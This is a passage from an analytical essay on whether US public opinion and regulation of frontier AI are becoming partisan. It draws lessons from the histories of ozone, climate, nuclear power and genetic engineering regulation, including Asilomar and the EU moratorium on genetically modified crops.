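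Trump is a plausible cause. Democrats may worry more about a powerful technology when they distrust the president in charge of it, and that September he was attacking "doomers" online. But conservatives were no less worried than they had been in 2023. In Politico's poll that month, Trump and Harris voters differed little on whether AI could destroy humanity, but they differed more on what to give up to prevent it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead over China.

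Milder remedies still have support in both parties. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 9% were opposed, too few to be a majority of either party.

Neither party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September in which voters preferred Republicans by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) put Democrats slightly ahead in early October, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. Results that vary this much within a month suggest most voters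 have no settled view of which party is better on AI.

Democratic politicians are trying to make AI a party issue. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports an analysis of 21 possible presidential candidates, commissioned by Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation. The candidates' mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October, and in press releases they wrote most about data centers and banning phones in schools. If AI becomes a Democratic issue, it may therefore be because of concerns about household costs and children, and warnings about extinction could become partisan by association.

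### The radical right and American populists

In other countries, the parties most hostile to AI are on the far left. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model identified 5,317 that connected AI with work, then sorted them by how the speaker described AI and what response they wanted. A researcher checked 538 speeches by hand and found that the model had correctly judged whether they were relevant 97.8% of the time.

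About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, and these parties mostly wanted to regulate or restrict it. Radical-right parties, like the mainstream right, usually described AI as an opportunity and wanted to invest in it and speed its adoption. Greens were evenly split between regulation and adoption, while social democrats leaned toward adoption. Earlier research had found that workers whose jobs are exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, so those parties had an obvious audience for warnings about AI. Chueri and Törnberg think they promoted AI instead because national strength and the fear of falling behind fit their existing message better than workplace rules do.

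This seems to conflict with the American right, where several well-known populists attack AI companies. Mills and Curi name Florida governor Ron DeSantis as one of the loudest Republican supporters of state regulation. Winsor (2026) warns in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that Senator Josh Hawley could outflank the Democrats with his anti-AI rhetoric. Steve Bannon helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

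Much of the conflict comes from the study's scope. It covers floor speeches in lower houses, which for the United States means the House of Representatives. Hawley is a senator, DeSantis is a governor and Bannon holds no office, so none of them could appear in it. The study is also limited to work, while conservative critics often talk about children, artists or states' rights. That limit explains less in Hawley's case, since he and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed in 2025 that companies be required to report layoffs caused by AI.

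Party systems matter too, because a European radical-right party can set its own line on AI, whereas American populists share a party with Trump, who wants AI companies to build quickly. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were, on average, somewhat more favorable to AI than opposition parties in the parliaments they studied. A populist can also despise the companies' owners and still want the country to lead in AI, so attacks on "Big Tech" don't guarantee votes for restrictions. On this evidence, American populist critics of AI exist but are unusual, and a coalition that depends on them could lose their support.

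### Ozone and climate change

Two earlier scientific warnings began with support from both American parties but ended very differently. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. President Reagan, who generally opposed regulation, supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 83–0.

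Climate change also seemed to be a bipartisan concern at first. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, and the Senate approved a UN climate convention in 1992. In a 1997 Gallup poll, about half of each party's supporters thought global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two fifths of Republicans. Most of that gap opened because more Democrats became convinced, and the gap over AI has opened the same way so far.

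The framing explanation is that ozone depletion was easier to understand and fear than climate change. People could picture a hole in a shield, they knew what skin cancer was, and they could blame one family of chemicals. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans before the government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. Climate change was gradual, its worst effects seemed far away, and nearly everyone's use of energy contributed to it.

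The rival explanations concern money and organization. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only a small share of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes. It endorsed international limits in 1986. Coal, oil and car companies had much more to lose from climate policy, and their lobbying groups and allied think tanks spent years disputing the science. The estimated costs and benefits to the United States also differed. In a 2007 comparison, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited official estimates of about $21 billion in costs and more than $3.5 trillion in benefits for the Montreal Protocol. For the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, he cited an estimate of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits.

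These explanations overlap. Most of the benefit from saving the ozone layer came from preventing skin cancer deaths, so skin cancer was a strong reason to act as well as a good message. Regulation was also partly responsible for the substitutes, because DuPont had cut back its search for them and stepped it up again only when it expected new limits.

Still, two comparisons favor the economic explanations. Britain and France heard the same warnings about skin cancer but resisted strict controls for longer, partly to protect their own CFC producers. In 2022, when climate policy was deeply partisan, the US Senate voted 69–27 for a treaty amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs. American manufacturers supported the amendment, and 21 Republicans voted for it.

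| Condition | Ozone in 1987 | Climate change | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Skin cancer | Gradual, and distant at first | Break-ins already; extinction hypothetical |
| Cause | One family of chemicals | Most energy use | Models from a few companies |
| Producers | Few, with other products to sell | Many, dependent on fossil fuels | Few, dependent on AI |
| Substitutes | Within reach | Costly for decades | None that does the same work |
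| Cost of acting | Low | High | Low for audits, high for a pause |
| Organized opposition | Weaker once DuPont changed sides | Strong and lasting | Well funded, though Anthropic backs some rules |

Like the ozone problem, AI involves few producers. Like climate change, it lacks substitutes and has well-funded opposition to regulation. The other similarities depend on the remedy. Audits and incident reports cost little, and a leading AI company already accepts them, as DuPont accepted limits on CFCs. A long pause would threaten the AI companies' main business, as deep cuts in emissions threatened coal companies. Opponents would also object that a rival country might not take part. That objection can defeat an agreement even without a split between the parties. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries such as China.

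### What hardening would look like

Several observations would show that the division over AI is becoming fixed:

- Conservatives become less worried about AI ending humanity. A flat line near 45% suggests they have not rejected the warning, while a fall after fresh incidents would suggest that they had.
- The gap is widest among the best-educated and most attentive people, as it became for climate change. This would mean that people were learning their party's position along with the facts.
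- Legislators split by party over mild measures. Republican votes against licensing would reveal little, since they have long disliked strong regulation. A party-line vote on a transparency bill like Idaho's would be much stronger evidence.
- Republican critics such as Hawley and DeSantis drop the subject or lose primaries because of it, and bills like the Frontier Act stop attracting sponsors from both parties.
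- The gap survives a change of president. If Democrats relaxed about AI under a Democratic president while Republicans grew alarmed, the current gap would mostly reflect distrust of whoever is in office. If liberals stayed worried and conservatives did not, AI would have come to resemble climate change.

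## How the framing of nuclear power affected its regulation

Americans in the 1950s mostly heard that nuclear reactors would bring cheap electricity and progress. By 1980 they were hearing far more about meltdowns, waste and cost. The agency that had promoted reactors was gone, and its successor enforced stricter rules under scrutiny from many congressional committees, state governments and courts. Utilities had also stopped ordering new reactors. The change in framing explains the stricter regulation much better than the industry's decline, although both happened in the same decade.

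### Seven descriptions of nuclear power

In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), William Gamson and Andre Modigliani traced how American media had described nuclear power since 1945. They studied television news, newsmagazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns, mainly from around the time of important events. They sorted the material into "packages", each built around a central idea that a metaphor, slogan or picture could call to mind.

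| Package | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Progress | Reactors are part of technological development and economic growth |
| Energy independence | Reactors free the country from foreign oil |
| Soft paths | Society should use less energy and get it from small, renewable sources |
| Public accountability | Companies profit from reactors without answering to the public |
| Not cost-effective | Reactors cost more than the alternatives |
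| Runaway technology | People have started something they cannot control |
| Devil's bargain | The benefits are real, but a terrible price will come due |

The progress package had almost no competition in these media until the 1970s. It appealed to radicals as well as businessmen. *'We Are All Harrisburg'* (Del Pero, 2015) quotes the 1962 manifesto in which Students for a Democratic Society imagined breaking up "monster cities" into smaller communities powered by nuclear energy.

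News coverage of two reactor accidents suggests how much the framings available to journalists mattered. In October 1966, the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit partly melted down, and the national media barely covered it. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, it dominated the news for days. By then, journalists could draw on several framings that were critical of nuclear power. But the Fermi 1 accident also received less coverage partly because the reactor was much smaller and no one was evacuated.

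Gamson and Modigliani treated media coverage and public opinion as parallel systems that influence each other, and did not claim that coverage caused changes in opinion. They argued that the coverage helped to make sense of puzzling poll results. For example, support for nuclear power had begun to fall before Three Mile Island, and many people who supported it in general did not want a plant nearby. The Los Angeles Times (1994) cites a 1971 poll in which 58% of Americans said they would accept a nuclear plant in their community. By 1978, 45% opposed building one near their homes, a much larger share than five years earlier.

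Public opinion after the accident followed the news less closely. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a polling firm with ties to the industry, reports that support for building more plants did not drop until three years later. The firm attributes the delay to an oil crisis that made the plants seem necessary in 1979, a need that had faded by 1982. If that is right, the energy independence package sustained support even while newspapers ran front-page pictures of the damaged plant.

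Studying general media also misses some early opposition to nuclear power, because opponents were making their case well before most newspapers repeated it. Olds's *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island* applied part of the same method to the opponents' own rhetoric and found four successive anti-nuclear packages in the 34 years before the accident.

### Headlines and hearings

Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power to test their theory that policy image and venue change together. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for their later book, lists their evidence, which includes magazine and newspaper indexes, congressional hearings, stock prices and regulatory records. They measured tone by having coders judge whether an industry leader would be pleased or unhappy to see each magazine article's title. They also recorded the number of congressional hearings,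 which committees held them, and whether the topic was critical of the industry.

Baumgartner and Jones found, in a 1991 article in the Journal of Politics, that the tone of coverage of nuclear power turned negative years before Three Mile Island. Congressional hearings became more frequent and more critical, and spread to new committees. They argue that the coverage and the hearings reinforced each other, as they did with pesticides.

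The timing shows that the accident did not start the process. It is harder to tell a new frame from new facts. In 1970 and 1971, for example, emergency cooling water failed to reach the core in small-scale tests in Idaho. A headline about that failure would count as negative even if the reporter supported nuclear power. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper that applied the theory to Britain, found partial support for it but argued that it dealt poorly with outside events.

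### From one agency to two

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC the job of both promoting it and protecting the public from it. The American center that tests AI models has a milder version of the same conflict.

The Atomic Energy Commission answered to a single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members mostly wanted more reactors. The committee could send bills straight to the floor. From 1951, according to Power Magazine, three of its members also sat on the Senate's appropriations committee for atomic matters. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for an accident to $560 million because insurers would not provide full coverage.

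The first opponents of nuclear plants were mostly local people who wanted to protect a view. Residents stopped a plant planned for the harbor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, and another planned for New York City's East River. Del Pero finds that these early campaigns seldom mentioned safety or contamination. They could block a plant at one site without changing the rules for later plants.

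Environmental law gave opponents more influence over the rules. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had not done this properly. The AEC then had to assess effects such as the hot water that reactors discharged into rivers, and opponents could challenge its assessment in each licensing case.

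Scientists raised a different complaint, about whether emergency cooling would work. The AEC held hearings on the question in 1972, and the Union of Concerned Scientists sent Daniel Ford to question the agency's witnesses. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019) portrays Ford as an unlikely threat to a powerful agency, an economics graduate still in his twenties. Under questioning, some of the AEC's own researchers said they doubted its safety assumptions. At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened its standards, lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal around the fuel from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. The change was modest, but the agency made it under pressure from a public hearing, while it was still promoting nuclear power.

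In 1974 Congress split the AEC, partly because of the oil crisis. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled safety, while a separate agency took over energy research, including work on reactors. According to a history quoted by Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, Congress wanted an agency to research all kinds of energy, and replacing the "anachronistic" AEC met little resistance. President Nixon, who wanted many more reactors, had proposed a separate regulator in 1973.

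The oil crisis can explain why Congress reorganized energy research that year, but the reason for giving safety regulation its own agency came from the complaint that the AEC was judging its own projects. This is probably the clearest effect of framing in the American case, though supporters of nuclear power also had a reason to want a separate agency, since a trusted regulator might make reactors easier to build.

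The split changed the regulator's mission more than its staff, most of whom came from the AEC. Nader recounts in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that in February 1976 an engineer who had just resigned from the NRC appeared before the Joint Committee with three engineers who had quit General Electric over reactor safety. Congress abolished the Joint Committee a year later. By then more than a dozen House and Senate committees had some authority over nuclear power, so a critic whom one chairman ignored could go to another.

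### Opponents with different reasons

The campaigns against particular plants united people who had little else in common. In Kern County, one of the most conservative places in California, large farming businesses and environmentalists fought a plant that would have supplied Los Angeles. They presented the plant as the city imposing on the countryside, and about 70% of voters rejected it. At Seabrook, New Hampshire, fishermen who feared that warm discharge water would put them out of work joined radical environmentalists in opposing the reactors. Like today's campaigns against data centers, each of these alliances demanded only that one project be rejected.

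Opponents of nuclear power had more trouble agreeing on methods. Williams's *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America* distinguishes those who worked through lobbying, ballots and licensing hearings from those who protested outside official channels. In 1977, the Clamshell Alliance occupied the construction site of the Seabrook nuclear plant, and police arrested more than 1,400 people.

The dispute over the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, involved both weapons and cost. The fuel is plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. President Carter tried to cancel a demonstration breeder at Clinch River, Tennessee, because he thought it would waste money and undermine his efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He used the first veto of his presidency against it, but Congress continued the project. Congress ended it in 1983, under the pro-nuclear Ronald Reagan,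 after its estimated cost had risen from $400 million to $8 billion and conservative groups had turned against it. Lawmakers had known about the weapons risk throughout, so the additional votes against the project probably came from those worried about the budget.

The disarmament movement and the movement against reactors mostly grew at different times. Fear of nuclear war was intense in the 1950s, but *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how it receded after the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. When opposition to reactors spread in the 1970s, it had no large disarmament movement to join. Some groups did link the two issues, notably Mobilization for Survival, founded in 1977, and Del Pero describes protesters combining them after Three Mile Island. But the largest disarmament campaign of the early 1980s asked the United States and the Soviet Union to freeze their nuclear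 arsenals and made no demand about reactors, so people who wanted disarmament could support it even if they also wanted more nuclear power plants.

### Three Mile Island and the states

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor shut down. Workers had left valves closed on the backup system, and a relief valve stuck open, which let cooling water escape. The operators misread the alarms, thought the reactor held too much water, and turned off the emergency pumps that were refilling it. Part of the core melted. Officials advised 3,500 people to leave, but about 150,000 did. Most later studies found little effect on local residents' health, though a few researchers dispute this.

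The coverage drew on ideas already in circulation. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* describes how public accountability and runaway technology became the main interpretations of the accident, and cites a Time cover headlined "Nuclear Nightmare". The utility, Metropolitan Edison, made the public accountability interpretation more convincing by playing down the danger. Carter privately accused it of protecting itself instead of the public.

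After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licenses for most of a year. It then required better training for operators, clearer control rooms, and emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant. These rules closely matched what had gone wrong, so the accident explains most of their content. But years of criticism probably made it harder for the NRC to treat the accident as one company's mistake.

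In 1976 California banned new nuclear reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. Montana, Oregon and Hawaii gave voters or legislators a veto over construction. Only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, so utilities argued that federal law preempted California's ban. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983 because the state had justified it as protection against the economic cost of plants that might have nowhere to send their waste. A ban justified by radiation safety would have been preempted. The law's stated purpose decided whether it survived, a much more direct effect than framing usually has.

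### Costs, demand and canceled reactors

American utilities ordered 231 reactors through 1974 and only 15 afterward, all before Three Mile Island (Delmas and Heiman, 2001, *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*). Between 1970 and 1989, utilities canceled 134 reactors after spending more than $15 billion on them.

The fall in reactor orders fits the economic explanation much better than the framing one. Delmas and Heiman date the decline to about 1971, when environmental groups began to use the courts successfully. But utilities ordered a record number of reactors in 1973, after coverage had turned critical and two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. They stopped after the oil shock that autumn. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, and in 1974 it did not grow at all. Companies that had planned for steady growth now had too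 many plants on order, and high interest rates made a reactor that took ten years to build very expensive.

There is stronger evidence that regulation contributed to the cancellations. A utility could not sell an unfinished reactor or convert it to another use, so it could not escape the interest and construction costs that each lawsuit or new safety rule added. State commissions also set electricity prices and often granted only part of the increases that utilities requested. In Louisiana, regulators refused to let one company charge customers for $1.4 billion it had spent on its River Bend reactor. Seabrook's first reactor began operating in 1990 despite opposition, but the delays and expense helped bankrupt its main owner, and the second reactor was never finished.

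Costs and framing were thus partly connected. Opposition produced rules and delays that raised costs, and the higher costs gave opponents another argument. But the industry also raised its own costs by building many different designs for more than fifty utilities, and some of the new rules corrected real dangers.

### France

France built most of its reactors in these same years, although public support for nuclear power fell there too, from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978. In 1977 one person died and about a hundred were injured at a protest against the Superphénix breeder reactor at Creys-Malville. The government continued its nuclear program, and nuclear plants eventually supplied more than 75% of the country's electricity.

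Delmas and Heiman explain the difference with a model. They place every possible policy on a line from most pro-nuclear to most anti-nuclear. In the United States, the agency proposes a point on the line, and Congress intervenes only if the policy falls outside a range it can tolerate. Courts can then move the policy within that range. When public opinion turned, the range shifted toward the anti-nuclear end. It also widened, because Congress was divided and found it harder to overrule a judge. Opponents who won in court could therefore move policy a long way.

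In France, the president and ministries chose the policy, party discipline kept parliament largely in support of it, and opponents had almost no access to the courts. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* notes that the government announced its main building program without public or parliamentary debate. Parliament first discussed it in May 1975, after construction had begun.

The comparison is strong evidence that unpopularity alone does not stop a nuclear program. It cannot show that the courts caused the different outcomes, because France also had little coal or oil of its own, a state-owned utility that could borrow cheaply, and a few standard designs that it built repeatedly. Delmas and Heiman also exaggerate how well France's institutions resisted its activists. French opponents had to wait for elections, but they could win. François Mitterrand dropped a planned plant at Plogoff, in Brittany,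 after winning the presidency in 1981, and a government that included the Greens decided in 1997 to close the Superphénix.

### Climate and electricity for data centers

The framing of nuclear power began to change again in 2001, according to Big Think, when the Bush administration revived the argument for energy independence. Ainsworth (2026), in a dissertation on how people talk about nuclear risk, describes a shift from a technology associated with catastrophe to one that many see as necessary for cutting carbon emissions. Data center operators then became wealthy new customers. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

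Regulation has moved in the same direction. Montana repealed its requirement for a public vote in 2021. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The Senate vote was 88–2, although *Can Nuclear Go Local* (Lovering and Hobbs Baker, 2021) reports that Republicans have long been 15 to 20 points more favorable to nuclear power than Democrats. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

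The NRC is still separate from the department that promotes reactors, but its instructions now include some concern for the industry's growth, which Congress had removed from the regulator's role in 1974. Local opposition may be harder to change than federal law. The National Academies' *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (2023) ranks public opposition among the main obstacles to new plants and says it has persisted through decades of research into why people object.

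## How the framing of genetic engineering affected its regulation

Researchers themselves raised the alarm about genetic engineering, whereas outside critics did most to change the framing of nuclear power. The researchers described a danger that a well-run laboratory could contain, and American officials wrote rules based on that description within two years. In the 1990s, Europeans who objected to genetically modified crops described a much wider problem, and legislators in Brussels were still responding to their objections in 2026.

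### The researchers' moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to add bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His group also considered putting the modified virus DNA into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, writes that another biologist telephoned Berg to object and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, for most of the controversy that followed.

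By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made bacteria that carried recombined genes for antibiotic resistance. Worried colleagues appealed to the National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Berg. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the NIH for guidelines and called for an international meeting.

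The letter's eleven signers admitted relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They included Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to lose from a pause. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the moratorium.

### Agreement at Asilomar

In February 1975, about 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met for three and a half days at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast. Berg had chosen them for their expertise. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The organizers excluded biological weapons from the discussion on the grounds that a 1972 treaty already covered them. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025)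 calls this reason a pretense and says the organizers feared an alarmist reaction. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own, but the participants never formally discussed it.

Containment made agreement easier because a scientist who distrusted an experiment could ask for a safer laboratory instead of a ban. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with barriers. Precautions ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. The statement also relied on biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It deferred a few experiments,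 such as those with toxin genes or highly dangerous microbes, and warned that serious problems might arise later from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture.

Other pressures pushed the scientists to agree. On the third evening, lawyers explained how an injured worker might sue them, and one suggested that the secretary of labor could set their rules. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to unite. The next day only four or five people voted against the organizers' statement, among them James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Cohen, who complained that he had not seen the final wording. A new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules a day later.

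The NIH guidelines of 1976 kept the same structure. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants, so it needed no new law, but it had no such power over private companies. The containment framing probably determined what kind of rules the scientists wrote. But the rules came quickly at least as much because the field was small and had one dominant funder, and because its members wanted to get back to work before someone else regulated them.

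### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments when the guidelines came out. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, packed two city council hearings that summer. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on work requiring P3 or P4 containment, and set up a board to examine the question.

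The board, whose members included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard 75 hours of testimony. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, it concluded unanimously in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council then passed an ordinance that required safety manuals, training for all laboratory staff and a city biohazards committee. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had proposed an amendment to ban the work completely, but it failed, Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The National Library of Medicine's history overlooks this ordinance when it says that no federal, state or local proposal for legal controls became law.

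The choice of question may have influenced conclusions about genetic engineering more than the choice of people. Members of the Cambridge board had no careers in molecular biology to protect, yet when the council asked them about public health, they gave almost the same answer as the scientists. This is some evidence against the explanation, often given by critics of Asilomar, that its conclusions were narrow because of who was invited. However, a single city with a powerful university is a weak test.

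Several bills in Congress in 1977 and 1978 would have extended the safety rules to private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy, who wanted an independent commission to regulate the research, said the Asilomar scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Universities and scientific societies lobbied against his bill, and its supporters disagreed with other legislators about whether federal rules should preempt stricter local ones like Cambridge's. Experts who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ.

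The bills failed, and the NIH substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978. Lobbying contributed, as did new evidence that made escape from the laboratory look harmless. Because the bills' supporters had accepted that escape was the problem, this evidence removed the main reason for a law, even though Congress had not settled who should own the technology or what companies should use it for.

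### Self-restraint or a narrowed question

Berg regarded Asilomar as proof that scientists could govern themselves, according to California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering*. Good evidence supports this view. Researchers accepted a real delay before anyone had been hurt, wrote strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. None of the disasters they feared occurred.

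Historians and sociologists have been more critical. Susan Wright, who compared British and American regulation of genetic engineering in her book *Molecular Politics*, argues that the NIH had already decided on voluntary controls, and that the organizers had to leave out military, industrial and medical applications to support that decision (quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*). Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that scientists limited the debate to the risks they knew best and then dismissed wider objections as ignorance. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut adds that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually made the public distrust them.

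Both sides largely agree on why the meeting succeeded, but they disagree about what was given up to achieve that success. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reports that when many of the meeting's leaders returned to Asilomar 25 years later, the consensus was that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organizers had limited it to safety.

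Weapons are a strong example for the critics. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and then secretly built a huge weapons program that used genetic engineering. A meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped it, but the treaty was a poor reason not to discuss weapons. Commerce is another good example. One participant, Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric, had engineered a bacterium to break down oil. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in his case that living organisms could be patented, so judges answered a question about ownership that the scientists had left aside.

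Jasanoff and her co-authors also describe the later fight over genetically modified crops as the public reopening everything that Asilomar had excluded. Their account captures what the fight was about, but it doesn't explain well why opposition was fiercest in Europe, where governments had asked broader questions from the start. The United States followed the Asilomar approach most closely, yet its dispute over crops was fairly mild.

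### American products and European processes

In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws were enough to regulate genetic engineering. The Food and Drug Administration would judge modified foods, the Department of Agriculture would look for threats to other plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency would handle crops that made their own pesticide. The government would regulate the product and largely ignore the process used to create it. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said that most modified foods would need neither special approval nor a label.

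The European Community took the opposite approach in a 1990 directive. Anyone who wanted to release a genetically engineered organism needed official approval, whatever its traits, while breeders who produced the same trait by exposing seeds to radiation did not. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986, and Germany followed in 1990, after several years of pressure from the Greens.

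At first the difference had little effect on shoppers. In early 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling tomato purée labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well. That autumn, American soybeans arrived in European ports with some modified beans mixed in, which Monsanto had designed to survive its weedkiller. Shoppers could not tell whether a packet of biscuits contained them.

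The shipments gave people with different complaints a common target:

- Food safety: Consumer groups said that nobody had tested the long-term effects of eating modified food.
- Consumer choice: Shoppers who did not think the beans were dangerous could still resent having no way to avoid them.
- Farming: José Bové's union of French small farmers, which destroyed modified maize seed in 1998, saw the crops as another step toward industrial agriculture.
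- Corporate control: Critics of globalization objected to seed patents and to contracts that stopped farmers from saving seed.
- Environment: Greenpeace and other groups expected harm to wildlife and the spread of modified genes to other plants.

They could all support a halt to new approvals. The European Union approved no new modified crop or food under its main release law after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced they would block further approvals until there were rules on labeling and tracing modified ingredients. People called this moratorium de facto because no law ordered it. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn shortly after those rules took effect.

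### Mad cows, farmers, supermarkets and institutions

The most popular rival explanation is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the British government admitted that the disease had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. The modified soybeans arrived months later with similar assurances. BSE very likely made Europeans less willing to trust officials about food, but it cannot explain the 1990 directive, and the tomato purée went on selling after the announcement. About 1.2 million people in Austria signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, before the country had found any cases of BSE.

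Farmers' interests explain part of the transatlantic difference. American growers exported large quantities of soy and maize and found that the modified varieties saved work. European farmers grew little soy, so they gave up little by rejecting it. Spain was an exception that supports this explanation. Its maize farmers had a serious caterpillar problem and began planting an insect-resistant variety in 1998.

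Supermarkets often acted before governments. The British chain Iceland removed genetically modified ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and larger competitors followed the next year. They were responding to customers, so the opponents' framing may have had much of its effect through shoppers. In the United States, fast-food companies and their suppliers had the same power as buyers. Around 2000, they refused genetically modified potatoes that regulators had approved, and Monsanto stopped selling them.

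Opposition in Europe led to a moratorium mainly because of how its institutions approved crops. National governments voted on approvals, so a determined minority could prevent the majority needed to pass them. The European Commission had the legal power to approve a crop anyway. It had done so in 1996 for a variety of maize, when France was almost alone in supporting approval, and the anger that followed made it reluctant to do so again. American opponents had no similar way to block a crop. In 2000, maize approved only for animal feed was found in taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products, but Congress did not change the regulatory system.

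BSE and the European approval process therefore explain the timing and length of the moratorium better than framing does, but framing better explains why the opposition was so broad and why governments made labels and traceability a condition of ending the moratorium. In 2006 the World Trade Organization ruled that Europe had unduly delayed approvals, but the ruling left those rules in place. American law also came to reflect consumer choice in 2016, when Congress required companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients. The same act preempted a stricter labeling law in Vermont.

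### Gene editing in Europe

Newer techniques such as CRISPR let breeders change a plant's own genes precisely without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that organisms made this way fell under the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. A small change made with these techniques therefore needed full approval, even if breeders could have obtained the same change by older methods.

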